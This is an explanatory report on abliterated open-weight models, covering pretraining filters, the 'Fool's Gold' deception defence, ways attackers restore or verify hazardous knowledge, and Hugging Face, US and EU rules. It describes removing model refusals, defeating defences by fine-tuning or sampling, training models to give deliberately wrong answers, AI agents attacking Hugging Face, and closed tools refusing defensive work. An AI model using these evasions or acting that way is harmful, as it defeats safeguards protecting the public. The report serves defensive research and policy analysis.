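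To build the filter, the researchers started from 24,453 scientific papers on subjects close to biological weapons. They had a language model pick out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training run contained fewer than two of the terms. The strong filter removed the rest.

A weaker version filtered the final phase of training more leniently. A second program read each flagged document and removed it only if it looked like dangerous biology, rather than something like a textbook chapter that mentions pathogens. This reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. Even with both programs running throughout, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

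O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to biological weapons. Models can do well on it without knowing any biology, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. They also used a second format, in which the model never sees the options together and the program checks which one the model assigns the highest probability, where guessing scores about 25%.

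| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous biology, options shown separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

In the second format, the strong filter reduced the model to guessing, with almost no loss of general ability. But the researchers stopped training the unfiltered model once it got half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right, so the experiment shows that a filter can remove a modest amount of knowledge from a fairly weak model.

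None of these models had refusal training, so their answers show what someone would get from a similar model after abliteration. The researchers also searched for changes to the models' activations that would bring out correct answers. The changes they found raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on questions in the second format. The researchers suspect the changes taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than uncovering hidden knowledge.

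### What it costs to put the knowledge back

An attacker can still teach a filtered model the material left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the dangerous papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breakers, one of the safeguards added after training, but didn't give the filtered models the dangerous knowledge they lacked.

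However, running ten thousand steps is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker with suitable text could reverse the filter for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the text to be the main obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

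That figure is only a rough guide to an attacker's costs. It includes the cost of writing the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The biology papers came from PubMed, a public database, but real weapons instructions would be much harder to find, and a person who had collected them would need the model less.

Maiwald and colleagues ran their own test on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, but someone could misuse them to design a more dangerous virus. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without any viral proteins. The larger models became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but stayed equally good at predicting them in other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly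 all of the lost ability and cost at most $80 for the largest model.

Restoring the ability was harder in larger models, so the difficulty could become a serious obstacle in much larger ones. Rathi and Radford (2026) also found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering works better at larger scale. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute.

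They got this result by removing individual tokens. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. A document on another subject can contain a few medical sentences, so a document filter must either let them through or discard the harmless text around them.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token better. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the ordinary training data, but once every 50 steps they took a step in the opposite direction on some of those documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how many tokens of medical text it took to train each model to match an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion parameters, it took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with the extra steps.

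That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data. The result isn't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their models predict medical text rather than how many questions they answer.

### Use in released models

Some developers already filter their training data. Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples. In biology, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins.

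The protection this gives the general models is hard to judge. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that no major developer had explained precisely what it filtered, how much it removed or how it checked the result. A filter may have to remove much more than OpenAI's did for gpt-oss, because a capable model can learn from whatever remains.

### Text the model can read

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

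The researchers argue that this matters less than it seems, because a person who can find the text can also read it. That is true when a single abstract contains the answer, but it's less convincing for a novice who has 50 papers and doesn't understand them, since language models are good at explaining and combining papers.

The same ability makes filtering less of a hindrance to legitimate users. A vaccine researcher who needs help with a filtered topic can put the relevant papers in the prompt. A company that hosts its model could also connect trusted customers to a database of restricted papers, but nobody can control who supplies text to an open-weight model.

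### Knowledge with two uses and skills with many

Information about how a virus spreads can help someone develop a vaccine or plan an attack, so any filter will remove some text that is useful in medicine. Filters also remove harmless text by mistake. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of what it removed was dangerous. It discarded over 8% of the training data.

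The experiments with medicine give some idea of the damage to neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi measured the probability their models assigned to the correct answers to exam questions, using a score that rises as that probability falls. In their largest model, filtering alone raised the score by 1.27 for medicine and 0.44 for biology. With the extra steps, the increases were 4.09 and 0.59, so those steps did much more harm to medicine than to biology.

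No developer would want to remove all medical knowledge from a model. Knowledge about weapons is a much narrower target, but it may be harder to separate from related knowledge than medicine is from biology. O'Brien and colleagues used the existing WMDP-Bio test as their definition of dangerous knowledge, without trying to settle what should count as dangerous.

Filtering is less promising for skills. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which a model can learn from almost anywhere in its training data. Programming seems closer to the second case, because a model learns to find security flaws from the same code and discussions that teach it to fix them. A filter that removed this skill would ruin the model as a programming assistant. This gap is serious because open models have become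 so good at hacking.

Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't protect a model that already exists, and a developer who later finds that the filter missed a topic has to retrain the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes an alternative in which training concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a chosen set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. The method tolerates some mislabelled documents, because part of what the model learns from them ends up in the same weights. Maiwald and colleagues note that it also yields two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for the public.

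### False answers after the edit

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models falsehoods. They had Anthropic's Claude rewrite the dangerous papers to include errors, then added the altered papers to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. The researchers think the altered papers may have exposed the models to enough of the subject to improve their guesses, without teaching them a coherent set of falsehoods.

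Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, also uses falsehoods but leaves the model's knowledge intact, training the model to give wrong answers only after someone has removed its refusals. The unedited model should still refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones correctly.

Russinovich, of Microsoft, removes the refusals from a private copy of the model and collects its answers to requests about chemical and biological hazards. The edited copy then rewrites each answer with one critical detail wrong, such as a quantity, a temperature or the order of two steps, and keeps everything else the same, including the confident tone.

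During training, the program repeatedly simulates abliteration. While the refusal direction is missing, it trains the model to give the false answers. While the direction is in place, it trains the model to behave as it did originally. The program minimizes the sum

error on the false answers + error on the original refusals + 2 × drift on harmless requests

where "drift" is the distance between the new model's probabilities for the next token and the original's. In a second stage, the program edits the current model, draws 16 answers to each request and has another model judge them. It then trains the model to prefer the answers that wouldn't work over those that would.

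The simulation is necessary because behaviour that a model learns in one state, edited or unedited, can almost disappear in the other. Russinovich showed this in a side experiment by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to begin certain answers with a harmless marker, "ABLITERATED!". After training under simulated abliteration, the probability of the marker was 0.5% in the unedited model and almost 100% after a real edit. After ordinary training, it was 78% before the edit and 0.1% after it.

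### How often the answers are wrong

Russinovich applied the method to eight models, then removed their refusals with a new edit. The table shows how many of their answers to unfamiliar hazardous requests had a fatal flaw, meaning the procedure would fail and a layperson wouldn't know why.

| Edited model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 13.0% | 50.8% |
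| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.9% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 18.6% | 89.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.8% | 85.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 9.8% | 51.1% |

Seven of the eight models passed the 40% threshold that Russinovich had set in advance, and the smallest Qwen3.5 model failed. The result for gpt-oss-20b is less impressive than it looks, because nearly half of its answers were already wrong without the defence.

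The false answers look much like real ones. On one set of forbidden requests, an automatic grader scored the quality of the edited Qwen3 14B's answers at 0.74 on average with the defence and 0.79 without it. Someone who only counted refusals would class the protected model as fully uncensored.

The size of the effect is uncertain because GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged the answers. An expert on chemical and biological weapons agreed with 86% of its "fatal" verdicts that the expert could assess, but found fatal flaws in about 40% of the answers GPT-4.1 had passed. GPT-4.1 also missed such flaws in unprotected models' answers, so correcting for this error roughly halves the estimated benefit.

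### Attackers who check

Russinovich argues that a source loses its value if its answers are often, though not always, wrong, nothing marks the wrong ones, and acting on one takes a lot of time and money. This is plausible for a novice working with chemicals or pathogens. Experts may spot the errors, but they also need the model less.

The argument depends on how hard the errors are to find. Comparing 64 answers to the same request yielded a complete and correct procedure for 8% of requests with Qwen3 14B, 25% with Gemma 4 and 63% with Qwen3.5 27B. These figures come from only 24 requests per model, but they are enough to show that the defence largely fails on Qwen3.5 27B. An attacker who could check every critical detail that Qwen3 14B proposed would succeed on 42% of requests. The rest would fail because the model never gave the correct value for some details.

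Outside information weakens the defence further. Fine-tuning the edited Qwen3 14B on hazardous answers from another source reduced the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 30%, compared with 20% for an edited model that never had the defence. Training that rewarded the model only for complying left more than half of its answers wrong, because such training rewards a confident false answer as much as a true one.

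Answers are easiest to check in programming, where an attacker can run the code. A false exploit fails within seconds and the attacker loses nothing by trying it, so wrong answers would be a nuisance rather than a deterrent. Neither filtering nor deception therefore offers much protection against hacking.

### People who aren't attackers

Many people use edited models for harmless purposes, and some may not know that their model has been edited. This defence could give them confident falsehoods. The effect also spreads beyond chemistry and biology. After the edit, 41% of the protected Qwen3 14B's answers to requests about other kinds of harm had a fatal flaw, compared with 8% without the defence.

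Some of the damage also affects people who use the model without editing it. The protected but unedited gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong values for ordinary laboratory procedures about 5 percentage points more often than the original. Most of the other models changed less.

A procedure that fails can still be dangerous, because a wrong quantity could cause an accident that the correct one would not. Such an accident would endanger neighbours and emergency workers as well as the person following the instructions. Russinovich found that 6.9% of the protected models' answers might be more hazardous than the originals, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from unprotected models.

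He recommends that developers warn users about the defence when they release a model. A warning wouldn't spoil it, since the aim is to make attackers distrust the answers. But whoever uploads an edited copy may leave the warning out.

Russinovich has not released any protected model, and he writes that using one safely would require better checks on the false answers. Like DDO, the defence fails if the original model is public, as it is for all eight models he tested. It is still easier to apply than filtering, because it works on a finished model and took about 30 hours for Gemma 4. It doesn't protect against jailbreak prompts, which leave the refusal direction in place and so don't trigger the false answers.

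Both defences also depend on what other developers do. An attacker who gets nothing useful from a filtered or deceptive model can switch to another open model that knows as much and has neither defence. The defences would therefore help most in the first open model to reach a new level of ability in biology, and only until a comparable model appeared without them.

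## Hugging Face's rules and the law on edited models

Developers can't recall a model once its weights are public, so defences in later releases don't affect edited copies already in circulation. Hugging Face can delete the copies it hosts, and lawmakers can decide what editors, developers and hosts must do. So far, Hugging Face has acted case by case, and the main legal rules in the United States and the European Union mostly don't cover this kind of edit.

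### What the content policy forbids

Hugging Face's content policy forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code (clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*). A model built to write ransomware clearly breaks this rule. An ordinary abliterated model is harder to classify. It will write malicious code for many of the people who ask, but its maker removed refusals in general and may have had no interest in hacking.

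Another clause fits abliteration better because it applies regardless of the model's purpose. Before uploading anything, users must take appropriate steps to minimize the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Someone who removes a model's refusals usually increases that risk. But ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, describes this in one place as a duty for all users and in another as a duty for Australian users. If the second description is right, the clause covers few of the people who publish edited models.

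Hugging Face doesn't need either clause to remove a model. It reserves the right to moderate other content in response to "evolving challenges posed by advancements in Machine Learning", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. Its terms of service also let it remove any content at its own discretion, according to ConductAtlas. Hugging Face could therefore remove edited models under its existing rules, but it leaves them up. The policy is dated 10 April 2025, seven months before Heretic came into use.

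Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The scan protects people who download a file from code hidden inside it. Abliteration only changes some of the numbers in the file, so an edited model can pass the scan and still write malicious code on request.

The platform therefore relies partly on its users to report models. Reporting a repository opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. If the community flags a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers three measures short of deletion: making it less visible in feeds and trending lists, asking for it to be made private, or restricting access to its files.

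### One removal in October 2026

In early October, Hugging Face took down an edited version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November that the same uploader still offered another edited GLM-5.3, whose files were available to anyone who accepted some conditions. The uploader claimed this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one model and not others.

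The company probably judged the first model by its marketing. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* lists marketing as one factor in deciding whether an AI project breaks GitHub's ban on tools for child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda and non-consensual sexual media. This is a reasonable way to judge intent, and advertising a model for hacking also helps people with bad motives find it.

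Changing a model's description doesn't change what the model can do. If two edited copies of GLM-5.3 refuse equally few requests, removing only the one with the more aggressive name doesn't hinder an attacker, who can use the other. Uploaders also learn to choose milder names.

But marketing doesn't explain every case. Stokel-Walker found other models on the platform that their makers openly advertised for offensive security. The makers of one said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. That is hard to reconcile with the platform's ban on content that attempts to generate malicious code.

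Hugging Face had also left up models that broke clearer rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, which the content policy forbids. A clearer rule on abliteration might therefore change little unless the company enforced it more consistently than its existing rules.

Hugging Face could reasonably leave most edited models alone, as GitHub does with security tools that can serve both attack and defence. GitHub allows these tools because it considers them educational and useful to defenders, though it may restrict a particular tool in rare cases of very widespread abuse, according to its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy. However, a host can often see malicious software being used against victims, whereas people use edited models privately, so abuse could become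 widespread without the host noticing.

### What the open-model alliance commits Hugging Face to

Hugging Face is a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies that Nvidia announced in July 2026. Nvidia has since bought Hugging Face. The alliance promotes open models for cybersecurity and wants defenders to have AI tools they can inspect, modify and run themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders' hands* (2026).

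Hugging Face's contribution to the Open Secure AI Alliance is a safe format for storing model weights, according to *NVIDIA Establishes Open Secure AI Alliance Following Hugging Face Hack*. Like the malware scan, this format protects people from harmful code inside a file but not from a model that has been edited to stop refusing requests. The contributions listed in the article don't include a promise to remove edited models or to check who downloads them. The alliance lobbies against blanket bans on open models, arguing that bans would weaken defenders and concentrate power in a few closed providers.

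Its main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Closed AI tools refused to help with the investigation because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from open weights and that refusals can hinder them. It is weaker evidence that edited models help defenders, because neither account describes Hugging Face's copy of GLM-5.2 as edited.

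### Deleting originals or acting on copiers

If Hugging Face decided to restrict edited models, it could start with the people who make them or with the accounts that publish compressed copies. 10a Labs expects action against the few accounts that publish many of these copies to have more effect.

Based on its figures, the 22 most productive makers had published about 1,080 of the 3,471 originals (31%) by March 2026. The three largest copiers had published 4,205 files, nearly four times as many.

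However, counting files exaggerates the advantage. Suppose an edited model exists as one original and two copies from different accounts. Deleting the original or closing one copier's account still leaves two versions that the public can download. To withdraw the model, the host has to delete all three, so it would do better to treat an original and its copies as a group. Uploaders usually state which model theirs came from, which would help the host group them. 10a Labs could identify the underlying developer's model for all but 6.3% of repositories.

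Working through groups would also spare ordinary models, because it would mean deleting individual repositories rather than closing whole accounts. 10a Labs reports that uncensored models make up 80% of the largest copier's output. If so, closing that account would also delete about 700 ordinary models. The true number could be much higher, because 10a Labs may have overstated the uncensored share. It gives the third-largest copier's share as 6%, but its own counts for that account imply only 1.4%.

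However Hugging Face removed models, some would reappear elsewhere. Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, banned models of real people after pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai users organized to save the banned models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face. Civitai had given uploaders a short grace period before the removals, which also gave these users time to save the models. WXXI News reports that Weidmann, Heretic's developer, is already preparing for removals by making sure his tool stays available.

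Removing edited models from Hugging Face would still deter some people who would download one but won't run even a simple program to make their own. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering such models to everyone is a different matter.

The lawful users who would lose most are also those who rely on finished copies, who may include hobbyists who want fewer needless refusals and small security teams in a hurry. Carleo and colleagues could edit the programming model they needed, as could any well-equipped security company. Researchers who study public edited models, as Young did, would lose some of their material too. If Hugging Face removed models by searching for words such as "abliterated", uploaders could stop using those words. The models would then be harder to count,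 and harmless users would find it harder to tell that a model had lost its refusals.

The evidence therefore seems to favor removing edited models built or advertised for attacks, along with their copies, and making the rest less prominent, rather than deleting every edited model. Researchers and experienced users would still have access to the remaining models, and fewer people would come across one by chance.

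### The position in the United States

In late April 2026, members of the House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models hosted by NCITE, a research consortium that the Department of Homeland Security supports. Representative Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available such software was "on kind of the black market right now". The models are readily available, but not on a black market. Most are on a well-known platform, where anyone can find them with an ordinary search.

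In early September, after the demonstration, Wright reported that there was still no federal policy requiring developers to build particular safeguards into their models. In August, the Trump administration had introduced voluntary checks under which the largest American developers would give the government new models before release. The checks exempted all open-source models, and the administration had not published what they involved.

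The scope of this exemption depends on how "open source" is defined. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a model's developer must publish the weights and disclose how it assembled the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none that did both. Read strictly, the exemption might cover none of these models. Wright seems to use the term in the looser sense of any model with downloadable weights.

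The exemption leaves out the models for which such a check would matter most. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI could test it with its refusals removed and decide not to publish it, but nobody has that choice after a release. Even without the exemption, the checks would not cover many of the models people edit, because they apply only to American developers. They would also not cover the edits, which other people make after the release.

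Lawmakers have instead focused on where models come from. In July 2026, they were considering measures to limit the use of Chinese AI systems, according to Mint's *Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir launch AI safety pact after rogue OpenAI cyberattack*. More than 20 companies signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

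A ban on Chinese models would have been an indirect way to deal with abliteration. Up to March 2026, 38% of the uncensored repositories that 10a Labs found came from Chinese models and 57% from Western ones. Editors could still have used American models, and people outside the United States could still have used both. The ban might have mattered more for the most capable models, since many of the leading open ones are Chinese.

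After Abliteration.ai's launch, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that American companies were "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation". A duty on companies that rent out edited models would be easier to enforce than one on anonymous uploaders, because a company has an address, a bank account and servers. But a federal rule for these services would not affect anyone running an edited model at home.

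### Why a compute threshold misses the edit

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

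Abliteration falls so far below this threshold that lowering the threshold by any reasonable amount would still not cover it. Consider a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two. Training this model therefore took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations.

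To find the refusal direction, an editor might run a 70-billion-parameter model on 256 requests of 100 tokens each. That takes 2 × 70 billion × 25,600 operations, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁵. An automated search that tries 100 versions of the edit and processes 100,000 tokens for each takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

| Step | Operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 times the threshold |
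| EU threshold for a modification | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | The threshold itself |
| Automated search for an edit | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | About 1 in 1.5 million |
| Finding one direction | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | About 1 in 600 million |

These operations may not count as training, because the editor only runs the model and then changes its weights using a formula.

The threshold makes sense for its main purpose. A modifier who uses a third of the original computing has probably added substantial new abilities, and the original developer can't be expected to answer for them. Abliteration removes a restriction on abilities the model already has, so the amount of computing it takes is almost no guide to how much it changes the risk. A threshold low enough to cover abliteration would also cover people who adapt a model for simple tasks, such as answering questions about a shop's opening hours.

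The Commission described the one-third figure as an indicator, so a edit below it could still arguably count as a significant change. If a highly capable model's refusals keep its systemic risk acceptable, removing them arguably changes that risk significantly, however little compute the edit uses. A court could accept this argument because the guidelines do not bind courts. It would then have to decide how many refusals an editor can remove before the change becomes significant, and Young's results show how much the measured number depends on the requests tested and the method of counting.

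Treating editors as providers might also achieve little. The Act's basic duties for providers concern technical documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data. For a modified model, these duties cover only the modification, and models under free and open-source licences are exempt from some of them. An editor could write one page describing how they removed a direction and still publish the model. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce that risk. An anonymous hobbyist is unlikely to do so, and the Commission might struggle to find them.

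The duties on the original developer are more promising. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the model's provider must assess and reduce that risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for signatories to build safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. An open-weight developer who follows the code therefore has to consider tampering before publishing the weights, when it can still decide not to. This threshold, too, can miss dangerous models. The model in the example above was trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the presumption would not apply to it, though the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

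In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that their models, including copies modified by others, did not enable catastrophic harm. The bill explicitly covered modifications other than fine-tuning, however little computing they needed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Critics of the bill feared that developers would stop releasing weights if they were held responsible for other people's changes. That fear was reasonable for models capable of catastrophic harm, because no defence reliably prevents such changes. But it is an objection to the rule only if developers should release such models at all.

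A licence could also forbid removing safeguards, which would give the developer a reason to ask a host to delete edited copies. GLM-5.2 came with the MIT License, which sets no limits on use, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. Its developer would have little basis for such a request.

### What hosts could have to do

Proposals for hosts cover two kinds of business. Hugging Face mainly distributes model files that people run elsewhere, while Abliteration.ai runs a model itself and sends the answers to its customers. Hugging Face may therefore be unable to use a safeguard that works for Abliteration.ai.

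One such safeguard is an output classifier, a separate program that reads the model's answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Removing the model's refusal direction doesn't affect the classifier, so a company could rent out an edited model and still block instructions for a nerve agent. This works only if the company runs the model itself and applies the classifier to every customer. Abliteration.ai lets its business customers add optional rules, which help them control their own staff but do little to stop a customer who wants the dangerous answer.

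Classifiers also make mistakes, and when dangerous requests are rare, most of the answers they block may be harmless. Suppose 100 of a service's 100,000 requests are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 95 dangerous answers and 999 harmless ones. Mistakes are harder to avoid in security work, because a defender and an attacker may need exactly the same code. Hugging Face had this problem when the closed tools blocked its investigation. A classifier limited to biological and chemical weapons would interfere with fewer lawful customers.

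Customer checks can deal with some of these cases. A host could let verified security companies ask for exploits while blocking the same requests from unverified customers. Abliteration.ai has objected that knowing who a customer is reveals little about what they intend to do, and that checks favour large providers. A host could meet the first objection by checking a customer's work as well as their name, though somebody would still have to decide who counts as a defender. Requiring checks only for the most dangerous subjects could limit the burden on small providers.

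For a platform that distributes files, the nearest equivalent is restricting downloads to approved users. One of the edited GLM-5.3 models that Stokel-Walker found already required users to accept a list of conditions before downloading it, but accepting them doesn't show that a user is trustworthy. Uploaders also normally control access to their own files on Hugging Face, so the person who edited a model may be the one deciding who gets it. The platform would have to check users itself, and any approved user could still share the file.

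The *International AI Safety Report* describes a narrower option, in which platforms limit access to models specifically trained for harmful purposes. This would cover a model fine-tuned to write fraudulent messages. But an abliterated model may have had no further training and no particular purpose, so the rule would miss it, as the EU's compute threshold does. A rule that covers both kinds of model would have to depend on how a model responds to requests for dangerous help. Hosts would then need to test at least the most capable models before listing them, and agree on how to score the answers.
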